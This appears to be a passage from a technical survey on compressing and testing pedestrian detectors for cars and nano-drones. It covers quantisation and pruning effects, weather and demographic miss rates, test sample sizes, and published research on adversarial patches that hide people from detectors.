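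The tiny network failed at 1 m/s even though it could process an image every 0.7 centimetres of flight, four times as often as the larger network, so a low frame rate can't explain the failure. Its collision output agreed with the labels on 78% of test images, compared with 84% for the larger network, and its steering errors were larger. At lower speeds the drone probably had time to recover from these errors.

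The new training data made a bigger difference than network size. The version 2 design scored 54% on the new test images when trained on the old data and 83% when trained on the new data, a gain of 29 points. The tiny network lost only 6 points by having about one-seventeenth as many weights. The comparison somewhat favours the new data, because the test images came from the same collection and Lamberti and colleagues designed the corridor to expose version 2's weaknesses.

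### Compression and degraded images

A compressed network that scores well on clear images may do worse on noisy or blurred ones. The most direct evidence for detectors comes from Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, who tested five sizes of YOLO12 on COCO images with added noise, blur, low contrast and heavy compression. Their figures give these average precisions for the smallest and largest detectors:

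| Detector and format | Clear images | Light noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 32-bit | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Smallest, 8-bit | 33% | 23% | 13% |
| Largest, 32-bit | 55% | 49% | 40% |
| Largest, 8-bit | 52% | 46% | 34% |

Quantisation lowered the small detector's score by 7 points on clear images, and noise did not increase that loss. The large detector lost 3 points on clear images but 6 in medium noise, so a test on clear images alone would have shown only half that loss. Detector size mattered more than number format. Medium noise removed 59% of the small 32-bit detector's score and 27% of the large one's. Blur affected the 8-bit and 32-bit versions about equally at most sizes. These scores average over all of COCO's object classes, so they don't measure how many pedestrians the detectors missed.

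Karimov and colleagues also tried calibrating with a mixture of clear and degraded images. This helped the largest detector in medium noise but made it worse on clear images, and it made almost no difference to the other detectors. These small effects are unsurprising because calibration changes only the ranges of the numbers, not the weights.

For a car, there may be little reason to use 8 bits. On the desktop graphics card in this study, 16-bit detectors matched the accuracy of 32-bit ones and ran slightly faster than the 8-bit versions at every size. Hasan and Peng found that 8-bit networks often ran faster than 16-bit ones on the Jetson, in some cases twice as fast, but were slower in 17 of 104 comparisons. The software sometimes has to convert data between formats, which uses up the time saved. A developer therefore has to measure the speed on the computer that will run the network.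 A nano-drone developer can't choose between the two formats, because GAP8 can't compute efficiently with floating-point numbers.

Hasan and Peng's main experiment tested 23 kinds of image degradation on four sets of crowd photographs. Reducing the networks from 32 to 8 bits made them less sensitive to degradation in 60 comparisons and more sensitive in 44, a split that could easily be chance. The changes in individual networks were real, though, and often altered which network did best. The networks counted people, and most did not draw boxes around them. The degradation was artificial.

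Four of the networks also marked each person's position. When the images were degraded, the share of people they found fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the share of their marks that were correct fell by only 1.3 points. The networks therefore mostly missed more people rather than raising more false alarms. A developer who monitors only false alarms in the field would notice little of this decline.

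Results at 4 bits are more worrying. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reports that a small transformer that classifies whole images lost 0.9 points of accuracy on clear images when its weights were reduced to 4 bits. It lost about 4 points with the strongest artificial noise and 5.6 with very low contrast. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lost almost nothing, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, so most of its weights must have stayed at higher precision. Its result is therefore poor evidence that convolutional networks withstand 4 bits better.

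Experiments on how pruning affects robustness have given conflicting results. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites experiments in which pruning after training made image classifiers more accurate and more robust to corruption. *Compress and Compare* (2024) cites others in which pruned networks often did worse on images unlike the training data. Both can be true, because mild pruning may remove only weights that had fitted chance details of the training images, while heavy pruning also removes weights that the network needs for unusual scenes. The result also depends on the retraining and the test images.

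The same work describes an object detector whose output became jittery after quantisation. Its developers noticed the jitter only when they demonstrated the detector on the device. Jitter barely affects a score that treats each image separately, but it would cause a tracker to compute false movements. A robustness test on the original network is therefore weak evidence for the compressed one, and the developer should repeat the test on the exact version that the vehicle will run.

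### Small, hidden and unusual people

*Compress and Compare* also cites Hooker and colleagues' finding that pruning barely changed classifiers' overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed rare subgroups. This harm is easy to overlook in overall figures. If people in reflective workwear make up 1% of a test set and pruning raises their miss rate from 20% to 40%, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

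Comparisons between small detectors show something similar for crowded scenes. Wang and colleagues trained many designs on CityPersons and on CrowdHuman, whose images contain 23 people on average, many of them partly hidden. The published recall figures give these miss rates:

| Detector | Weights | Operations per image | Miss rate, CrowdHuman | Miss rate, CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11n | 2.6 million | 6.3 billion | 32.2% | 48.7% |
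| YOLO26n | 2.4 million | 5.4 billion | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| DensePed-Lite | 2.5 million | 5.5 billion | 28.7% | 47.1% |
| YOLOv11s | 9.4 million | 21.3 billion | 28.1% | 45.9% |
| RetinaNet | 46.4 million | 199.7 billion | 34.6% | 49.1% |

On CityPersons, YOLO26n and YOLOv11n have almost the same average precision (59.5% and 59.6%) and a similar share of correct boxes, but YOLO26n misses 1.7 percentage points more of the people. Comparing only average precision would hide this difference. A larger network usually helps, as it does with YOLOv11s over YOLOv11n, but design matters too. RetinaNet, an older detector, has 18 times as many weights as YOLOv11n but misses more people.

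DensePed-Lite detects pedestrians nearly as well as YOLOv11s with about a quarter of the computation. One of its changes lowers a box's score when the network's estimate of the box's edges is uncertain, so that non-maximum suppression is less likely to keep a poorly placed box and delete a well-placed one. All these miss rates depend on the confidence threshold, so small differences between detectors mean little.

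The high miss rates on CityPersons are partly due to image size. Wang and colleagues' networks take images 640 pixels wide, but the original street images are 2,048 pixels wide, so a person 45 metres away shrinks from about 93 pixels tall to 29. Jafari and colleagues' tiny network missed more people at smaller sizes, with miss rates of about 20% for people between 32 and 72 pixels tall, 27% for those between 20 and 32, and 41% for those between 12 and 20.

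When compressing a network, developers can try to preserve its accuracy on the people it is most important to detect. *Fisher-aware Quantization for DETR Detectors with Critical-category Objectives* (2024) describes how to choose number formats to preserve accuracy on critical object classes instead of average accuracy over all classes. The same method could be applied to a group within a class, such as pedestrians in dark clothing, but only if the developer has enough labeled images of that group to measure the loss.

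### Training a small network to be robust

The least demanding method is augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and requires no extra computation in flight. Lamberti and colleagues flipped their images, changed the brightness, and added blur and vignetting. Zango and Lan report that replacing the background behind a person improved position estimates by up to 40% in places that were not in the training data.

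Scarciglia and colleagues trained a network to guide a nano-drone through gates, first on 600,000 simulated images augmented with noise, blur and other changes, then on 70,000 real ones. Converting the network to 8 bits raised its average error only from 1.40 to 1.45 pixels, and the drone flew for over four minutes without a crash in a room that was not in the training data. However, people vary much more than gates, which are rigid and have a known shape.

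Augmentation can also give the network a more useful input. Jafari and colleagues subtract the camera's own movement from successive frames and feed the remaining motion to their detector. Without these motion inputs, a test version of the network scored nearly as well on artificial clips (0.55 against 0.58 average precision) but far worse on real drone photographs turned into short clips (0.05 against 0.32), a problem that testing on artificial clips alone would have hidden. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a cheap computer for small drones, the finished system ran at 32 frames per second, against 2 for YOLOv8n. It is likely to be weakest at detecting people who stand still, since they produce little of the motion signal it relies on.

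Adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate attacks. For each training image x, a program searches the perturbation set S(x) for the version that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error:

minimise, over the weights, the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of the error on x′ ]

With seven search steps per image, adversarial training takes about eight times as long as ordinary training. It also makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, especially if the network is small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues trained two classifiers on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.7% to 79.4% for the smaller network and from 95.2% to 87.3% for one with layers ten times as wide. Under attack, both classified fewer than half the pictures correctly,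 compared with almost none after ordinary training. Classifying small pictures is simpler than finding pedestrians, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a detector would lose.

Pruning such a network in the usual way may remove the weights that help it resist attack, because they contribute little on ordinary images. *HYDRA* (2020), a pruning method by Sehwag and colleagues, avoids this by choosing which weights to keep according to the network's error on attacked images. The same approach would work for rain or darkness if the training set included them. Quantisation also needs care, because it can make networks easier to attack, according to earlier findings cited in *Recti-Q*.

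*Recti-Q* repairs a network after compression. It freezes the 4-bit weights and trains a small correction to the last layer, which adds about 1% to the file. The correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to low contrast but only 0.4 of the 4.3 lost to noise. Sending it to vehicles already in use takes little data, but it can't restore details that the earlier layers have lost.

### Choosing what to give up

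When a detector is too slow, the developer can shrink the network, shrink the image, slow the vehicle or move the computation elsewhere. A smaller network makes sense when the delay between frames limits safety. In Niculescu and colleagues' braking tests, raising the frame rate from 8.7 to 12.8 frames per second allowed the drone to stop safely from 1.65 m/s instead of 1.41 m/s. Beyond a certain frame rate, as with the tiny PULP-Dronet, a faster network helps little and the lost accuracy matters more. A small network is also easier to verify.

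Halving an image's width and height cuts the computation to about a quarter. Gauerhof and colleagues found that miss rates rise steeply as people get smaller in the image, so shrinking the image is usually a bad choice for a car. Accuracy suffers less on a nano-drone flying close to someone, because the person's body fills the image. The fastest version of PULP-Frontnet uses smaller images to reach 135 frames per second, although Zango and Lan note that it estimates the person's orientation less accurately.

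Slowing down gives the detector more time without reducing its accuracy. The drone in the stopping-distance example detects a person 2 metres away and has 1.5 metres in which to stop. If it takes up to two frame intervals to react, it can fly at 2.6 m/s with a detector running at 18 frames per second, but at only 1.0 m/s with the object detector on GAP8, which runs at 1.6 frames per second. The lower speed may be acceptable around a stationary person, because the slower detector can tell people from walls. But flying slower doesn't reduce how far a person walks before the drone reacts. The slower detector can take 1.25 seconds to respond, and in that time someone walking towards the drone at 5 km/h covers 1.7 metres, more than the 1.5 metres available for stopping.

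Off-board computing avoids the limits of the chip by sending images to a larger computer over a radio link. Niculescu and colleagues point out that the delay varies, the drone has to stay within a few tens of metres, interference corrupts the data, the radio uses a lot of power, and an attacker can intercept or block the signal. A car, or a drone near people, would still need an onboard way to stop safely when the link fails. The link is better suited to work without a deadline. Lamberti and colleagues, for example, used the drone's Wi-Fi to collect training images but ran all the navigation on the onboard chip.

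## Testing in poor light, bad weather and crowded scenes

Once the network runs on the vehicle's computer, the developer has to measure how often that version misses people in the conditions where it will be used. A single miss rate is a poor guide, because easy images usually outnumber hard ones. The standard CityPersons benchmark includes only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues list almost equal log-average miss rates on this benchmark for two published detectors, 8.8% for APD and 8.7% for F2DNet. For people who are less than 65% visible, the rates are 46.6% for APD and 32.6% for F2DNet.

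### Dividing the conditions into slices

A slice is the part of the test data that shares a condition, such as night or partial occlusion. The developer starts from the operational design domain, for which Fraunhofer suggests limits such as people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres from the car and less than half hidden. Within those limits, the developer lists the conditions likely to cause misses, such as darkness, glare, blur, crowds and long distance. For each slice, the developer sets a maximum miss rate and a limit on false alarms, gathers images and runs the test. The developer then reports the result for the worst slice alongside the average. If a slice fails, the developer can add training images or another sensor, or exclude that condition from the operational design domain.

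Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, describes a protocol for choosing test images when there is time to examine only some of them. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, proposed the slices, and Hüger reduced the list to six that simple software could recognize. Each slice has a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

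Severity is the harm a miss could cause, exposure is how often the condition arises, and detectability is how easily the detector should handle that condition. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the detector too much. All four are engineering judgments. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices.

Hüger applied the protocol to 1,000 road images from the Zenseact Open Dataset and selected the 200 with the highest scores:

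| Slice | Signal | Weight | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Low brightness, many dark pixels | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Person partly behind a vehicle | Detected person's box near or overlapping a vehicle's | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Small or distant person | Small detected box | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Motion blur | Low sharpness | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
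| Glare | Many bright pixels, high contrast | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | Number of people detected | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |

The detector, YOLOv8n, had a "critical failure" in 98.5% of the selected images and in 34.0% of 200 random ones. Most of this difference comes from how critical failure is defined. A missed person counts only if the image belongs to a slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belong to none, so a random selection could score only about 37% on average even if the detector missed someone in every image. Among the random images in a slice, roughly nine in ten contained a miss. The protocol's main benefit is that all the images it selects for testing show the chosen conditions.

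The overall miss rate was lower in the selected images (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). Three of the six signals depend on the detector's own boxes, so if it finds nobody in an image, the software can't tag that image as showing a small, hidden or crowded person. The selection therefore favours images in which the detector found someone. A second detector or human labels would reduce this problem. Both miss rates are high, probably because Hüger shrank the images to 640 pixels and many of the people were far away, so they don't show how well the detector finds people near a car.

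The collection contained only two night images and three with glare. The protocol selected both night images but none with glare, because an image with glare alone scores 0.11 and there were more than enough images with small pedestrians, which score at least 0.15. Hüger reports that there is too little evidence for night and glare and recommends a quota for each slice in future. Even with a quota, the developer would still have to film at night to get more night images.

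Labels are another source of error. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to label properties of the people in each image. A search program then looked for combinations of properties with high error rates. Wrong labels make the error rate for such a group look lower than it is. Suppose a detector misses 30% of people in dark clothes and 10% of everyone else. If only 60% of the people labeled "dark clothes" really wear them, the measured miss rate for the group is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%.

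A developer who has checked a sample of the labels by hand can correct for labeling errors. The simplest correction assumes that these errors are unrelated to detection errors, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the two are sometimes related. For example, someone standing in deep shadow may be hard for both the labeling network and the detector to recognize.

### Real fog, rain, snow and darkness

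Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They then tested them on ACDC, a separate collection of real images taken in bad weather and at night. The published recall figures give these miss rates for people:

| Detector | Clear (4,242 people) | Fog (238) | Snow (778) | Rain (1,826) | Night (829) |
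|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 55% | 61% | 61% | 66% | 75% |
| YOLOv8m | 46% | 54% | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| YOLO11m | 45% | 55% | 53% | 58% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 41% | 47% | 44% | 52% | 61% |
| DETR | 45% | 47% | 47% | 56% | 69% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. In fog, YOLO11m's average precision for people was a tenth lower than in clear weather. An average over all object classes would have hidden this drop, because the combined figure for cars, buses, trucks and people was slightly higher in fog (68.8% against 68.2%). Higher scores for buses and trucks offset the drop for people, but the fog images contain only 23 buses.

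The two collections differ in their cameras and streets as well as their weather, so the losses that Mahin and colleagues attribute to weather may come partly from those other differences. They could have separated these effects by testing on clear-weather images from ACDC, but they did not. The comparison between fog and night is more reliable because both sets come from ACDC. The detectors had never been trained on bad-weather images, so a developer who includes such images in training should get better results.

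YOLO11m's mistakes at night were mostly misses. About 74% of its boxes for people were correct at night, compared with 75% in clear weather, and its confidence scores matched the share of correct boxes at least as well as they did in clear weather. Both checks cover only the boxes the detector produced, so neither counts the people it missed.

Lowering the confidence threshold at night finds more people but can produce many false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold for YOLOv8x on clear days so that it missed at most 20% of objects of all classes. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%, and lowering it enough to get back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses just under 20% with 1.6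 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A car using this method must identify the weather, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

### Artificial corruption and unfamiliar data

Collections of real bad-weather images are small. DAWN has 1,027 images, and Foggy Driving, which Taylor and colleagues also list, has 101. Researchers therefore also add artificial noise, blur and weather to ordinary photographs. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes the best-known set for detectors, COCO-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to every image at several strengths. With five strengths, COCO's 5,000 validation images become 475,000. The altered copies show the same people in the same clothes, so they add no evidence about how well a detector finds other people.

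Artificial corruption lets the tester compare the same scene with and without blur, so any difference in the result must come from the blur. The tester can also find the strength of corruption at which the detector stops working. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three recent YOLO versions and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, and found that all of them lost accuracy steadily as corruption grew stronger. But many of these corruptions ignore distance, while real fog hides a distant person much more than a near one. Some newer benchmarks use the geometry of the scene to imitate this effect.

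A detector can also fail on ordinary images from an unfamiliar source. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) trained detectors on one collection and tested them on others. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the tests counted only the object classes that both collections label. Detectors trained on narrow driving collections seem to become especially specialized to them, perhaps because all the images share a similar viewpoint.

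Training on more images from one source does not ensure that a detector will work on images from another. *Descriptor* (2026) compared collections of visible and infrared images and found that detectors trained on LLVIP, a night-time collection much larger than most of the others, did poorly on the other collections. Developers should therefore keep at least one whole collection, recorded in a different city with a different camera, out of training and use it only for the final test.

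### Children, skin tone and posture

There is strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found this bias in 27 of 33 older methods, which missed children 1.3 times as often on average. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors on images of 19,524 adults and 591 children. In the final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, every detector did worse on children, and the average miss rate was 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults.

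The cause is less clear. Li and colleagues suggest size, because children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. Training data could also contribute if it contains few children. Comparing children with adults of the same pixel height would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a car has less distance in which to stop for a child than for an adult who looks the same height. For example, a child 1.1 metres tall at 22 metres looks as tall as an adult at 34 metres. A requirement based on distance therefore has to use the pixel height of a child.

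Findings on skin tone conflict. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin in BDD100K, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. The first version of Li and colleagues' study reported a miss rate 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people. The final version, with the same number of skin-tone labels, reported an average miss rate 0.4 points higher for light-skinned people, which is not statistically significant. Results conflicted across detectors. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while none of the four pedestrian-specific detectors had a significant gap.

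The cause of a skin-tone gap in detection is hard to identify from real photographs, because skin tone may go along with differences in lighting, clothing or distance. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, used the CARLA driving simulator as well as real images, so that they could change the person, the fog and the darkness separately. They found differences linked to skin tone and body size that depended on the mix of people in the scene. The evidence does not support assuming that the skin-tone gap has the same size or direction in all detectors, so developers have to measure it on each detector, by day and by night.

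Detectors can also miss women more often than men at night, even when the rates are nearly the same by day. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 17.2% for men and 17.3% for women in daylight, but 33.2% for men and 36.6% for women at night.

Posture also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss more people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight arms. The side view is the most worrying because a car's camera usually sees people crossing the road from the side. Hidden legs also caused more misses than hidden heads. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight, missed 5.6% of people at a confidence threshold of 0.25. A hidden ankle raised its miss rate by about 6 points and a hidden nose by less than 3. These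 detectors seem to depend most on seeing the legs, which parked cars often hide.

### How many people a test needs

The 3/n limit for driving records also applies to detection tests in which the detector misses none of n independent people. Even if a detector misses none of the 348 nearby pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images, the result supports only a claim that its miss rate is below 0.9%. A single miss raises the limit to about 1.4%. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 people and no misses.

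This applies to each slice separately, and slices are often tiny. Li and colleagues' percentages for children in rain are consistent with a sample of only 20. Even a detector that found all 20 could have a true miss rate of 14%. The average gap between children and adults was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3), but in rain it was no longer statistically significant for three detectors. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias against children, but 20 children are probably just too few to establish the gap. In very large samples, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report a measure of how large each difference is.

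Testing many slices increases the number of people needed in each one. If a developer calculates 95% limits for 20 independent slices, the chance that at least one limit is too low can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the developer can use 6/n instead of 3/n, which doubles the sample needed for the same limit.

The word "independent" matters most. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 300 images of a person who stays in view for ten seconds, but these images are so alike that they count as far fewer than 300 independent tests. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations is:

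effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of images of people, m is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. Suppose a test has 30,000 images, 30 of each of 1,000 people, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 1,900 images. If the detector misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.16%, compared with 0.01% if all 30,000 images were independent. Different people filmed on the same street on the same night also share their lighting and camera, so the developer should spread the recordings over many places and dates.

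*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a detector that stops a factory robot arm when someone comes near. On a deliberately difficult test set, it missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or 25.2%. The safety requirement allowed fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If misses were independent, the chance of nine in a row would be 0.252⁹, or about 4 in a million, which is below 1 in 100,000. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that this calculation holds only if there are no systematic errors, and they found some. The difficult cases included a person bending down to tie a shoe and another whose body was mostly hidden by a box.

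The calculation also wrongly compares a probability for nine frames with a limit per hour. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 12,000 groups of nine. If someone stayed near the robot, the detector would miss them in all nine frames of a group about once every 20 hours, even if misses were independent.

### Simulated and generated images

Simulation can supply scenes that are rare or too dangerous to stage, cover them systematically, and give the exact position of every person. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulated images behind the SMIRK braking system, which show one pedestrian at a time, to groups of up to three people crossing from either side or both. Combining the groups with different starting times produced 104 crossing patterns. The software matches real videos to these patterns, so a developer could use it to find patterns missing from the real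 test videos. It matches only movement, so a good match doesn't mean that the simulated people look real.

Artificial fog shows what a simple model can and can't do. Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used set, adds fog to clear street photographs with a formula of this form:

new brightness = t × original brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness, where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With a visibility of 150 metres, β is about 0.02 per metre, so a person 45 metres away keeps 41% of their contrast. The formula correctly makes distant people fainter, but it uses a single fog density for the whole scene and leaves out glowing headlights, wet roads and droplets on the lens. Li and colleagues therefore avoided artificial weather, but this left them with too few real images of fog and snow to analyse.

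A developer can measure the gap between simulation and reality by rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator and running the same detector on both versions. The developer should compare which people the detector misses as well as how many, because the miss rates can match even when the detector misses different people. For example, if it misses 20 of 200 people in each version but only five of them are the same, the simulation predicted only a quarter of the real misses. The developer should make this comparison in every slice, because a simulator that is accurate in daylight may be poor at night.

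Simulated tests can make a detector look worse or better than it is. It may fail on an artificial texture that no camera would record, or succeed because every simulated person has the same clean outline. The original SMIRK images include a child and men and women in business or casual clothes, far less variety than on a real street. If the developer trains and tests in the same simulator, the detector may also learn the simulator's quirks and score well because of them.

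Image-generating networks can produce more variety, but they introduce their own errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched existing test images partly because generated ones may differ from real ones in ways that bias the result. A generated figure may also have a distorted body or stand in the wrong place, so someone has to check the labels. Simulated and generated images are therefore most useful for finding weaknesses, which the developer can confirm with real images. They are weak evidence for a low miss rate, and counting them in the n in 3/n would be a mistake unless the developer has shown that results on them predict real misses.

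### The view from a drone

Driving images are a poor substitute for drone images. From directly above, a standing person is a head and a pair of shoulders about half a metre across. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a person 100 metres away is about 28 pixels tall from the side but only 8 pixels across from above. The usual IoU test is also very strict at this size. If the detector's box is 8 pixels square and 3 pixels off to one side, the IoU is 0.45, which counts as a miss, although the box is only about 20 centimetres off. For very small people, a limit on the position error in metres is more meaningful than IoU.

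A drone tilts forward when it flies fast, which moves people up in the image. On a nano-drone with a 60-degree field of view and images of 160 by 96 pixels, a tilt of 20 degrees moves a person from the middle of the image to the top edge. The developer therefore needs separate test subsets for flight speed and camera angle, as well as for height and light.

The effect of vibration depends on the camera. If the drone shakes at 50 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the view turns by half a degree. This smears the high-resolution image by about 15 pixels, nearly twice the width of the person seen from above. In the nano-drone's image, the smear is only about one pixel, and a nearby person fills much of the frame. Images from a camera on a pole would have the right viewpoint but none of this blur, so the test needs images recorded in flight.

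Flight tests need the same statistical analysis as image tests. Even if PULP-Dronet's 12 successful street flights with a person present were independent, its true failure rate in such flights could still be as high as 22%. Filming from the air produces far more images, but not necessarily more evidence. A drone that hovers above 20 people for ten minutes at 30 frames a second records 360,000 views of the same 20 people.

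## Testing against deliberate deception

A low miss rate on ordinary test images is weak evidence that a detector can withstand a deliberate attack. The best-studied attack on person detectors is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that someone wears, carries or puts up in view of the camera.

### How a printed pattern hides a person

A detector misses a person when its confidence score for that person falls below a threshold. The score depends on the pixels in and around the person, and certain combinations of colour and shape lower it far more than their size would suggest. A search program can find such a combination by testing many variations on the detector. Some patterns also displace the bounding box or make the detector report a different class. In an early experiment, one pattern came to resemble a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" score seemed to outweigh the "person" score.

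Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, carried out that experiment on the detector YOLOv2 with a patch about 40 cm square. They digitally pasted patterns onto people whom the detector had already found in a set of photographs. The detector found 26% of these people with the best pattern and 87% with a patch of random noise. They also filmed people holding printed patches, which generally worked, but they report no success rate for them. The patch had to be near the middle of the body, and it worked poorly on Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design.

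### Recent tests on people

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 printed patterns with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres and at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. The patterns lost much of their effect with distance, as average precision for people rose from 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. They also worked less well in bright light. Defences against the patterns did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

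Image resolution probably explains part of why the patterns weaken with distance. In the images that Feifel and colleagues used, a sheet of A4 paper is about 23 by 33 pixels at 22 metres and 11 by 16 at 45 metres, which leaves few pixels for a detailed pattern. A car at 50 km/h has to detect a person at 25 metres or more, so a pattern that works only within a few metres would often take effect too late to prevent braking. But the small drone in the stopping-distance example has to detect people at 2 to 3.5 metres, where the patterns are strongest.

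*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test over longer distances, in which a person with an A4 patch on the chest stood facing a vehicle and was filmed from 20 metres down to zero. The new pattern kept the person undetected for longer than rival patterns did. The test covers the range a car needs at 30 km/h with Euro NCAP's braking, but not at 50 km/h. The background, light and vehicle position may have differed between the recordings with and without the patch.

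*AdvSerial* (2026) tested attacks on fixed cameras looking down from 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors, and found no significant difference in success between the two settings. Its definition of success favours the attacker because it includes any box with an IoU of 0.5 or less, even one for which a car might still brake.

Patterns have also become better at fooling different detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can observe a detector's output but knows nothing about its design or training. They report higher success across several detectors than earlier patterns achieved.

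Conspicuous patterns reduce detection more than natural-looking ones, so an attacker who wants to avoid attention has to accept a weaker effect. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues digitally applied 94 patterns made with full knowledge of 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people was only 31%. Two methods that produce natural-looking patterns left it at 71% and 73%, compared with 34 to 44% for three methods whose patterns look less natural.

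These experiments measured detection, not braking. A second sensor would help only if the car could brake without a camera detection. SMIRK required one, so hiding a person from the camera detector would prevent braking even if the radar had found them. Letting the radar trigger braking on its own would remove this weakness but cause more false alarms.

### Pulling a nano-drone off course

PULP-Frontnet, the person-following network, has no confidence score to suppress, so an attacker tries to change the position it outputs. *Flying Adversarial Patches* proposes putting the pattern on a second drone, which the attacker could move to wherever the pattern would have the most effect in the first drone's image. The study tested this only on stored images.

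Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, then flew it. They wanted the first drone to leave the person and follow a chosen curve that swung up to half a metre to each side:

| In view of the first drone | Average distance from the attacker's curve |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
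| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

With both in view, the drone flew 23 centimetres closer to the curve than when it simply followed the person. This modest effect is about the size of the standard deviation within each experiment. In the second half of that flight, the person drew the drone away from the attacker, and Hanfeld and colleagues attribute part of the low error to the path the person happened to take. The patch also caused so much drag that the attacking drone could not fly fast. The flights show that a pattern can disturb the drone, but they are weak evidence that an attacker could steer it reliably. Even so, a 23-centimetre error would use up almost half of a 50-centimetre safety margin.

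The attack requires full knowledge of the network, and this network is public. Converting the network to whole numbers (quantisation) gave little protection. With the best search method, a pattern made for the full-precision network worked almost as well on the quantised version as one made specifically for it.

### Whether attacks belong in a safety requirement

One argument for leaving attacks out is that people have little motive to attempt them. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put an obstacle on the road without knowing anything about neural networks, and someone who wears an adversarial pattern mainly endangers themselves. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues wrote in *Detection as Regression* (2020) that they knew of no real attacks outside research. Printed patterns also become less effective with changes in distance, angle and light. Developers can't estimate the rate of attacks from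 driving records because it depends on what people decide to do, so attacks are hard to include in a limit on injuries per kilometre.

Supporters of testing against deliberate deception can point out that similar failures happen by accident, as with the reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests. The random-noise patch that hid one person in eight was also made without searching for a weakness in the detector.

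Another reason is that a pattern that works on one car could work on every car with the same software, whereas an obstacle on the road affects only the cars that reach it. The person harmed may also not be the one who made the pattern. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier attack in which a patch placed in a corner worked while covering less than 0.5% of the image. A poster beside the road might therefore hide other people, although that attack was digital.

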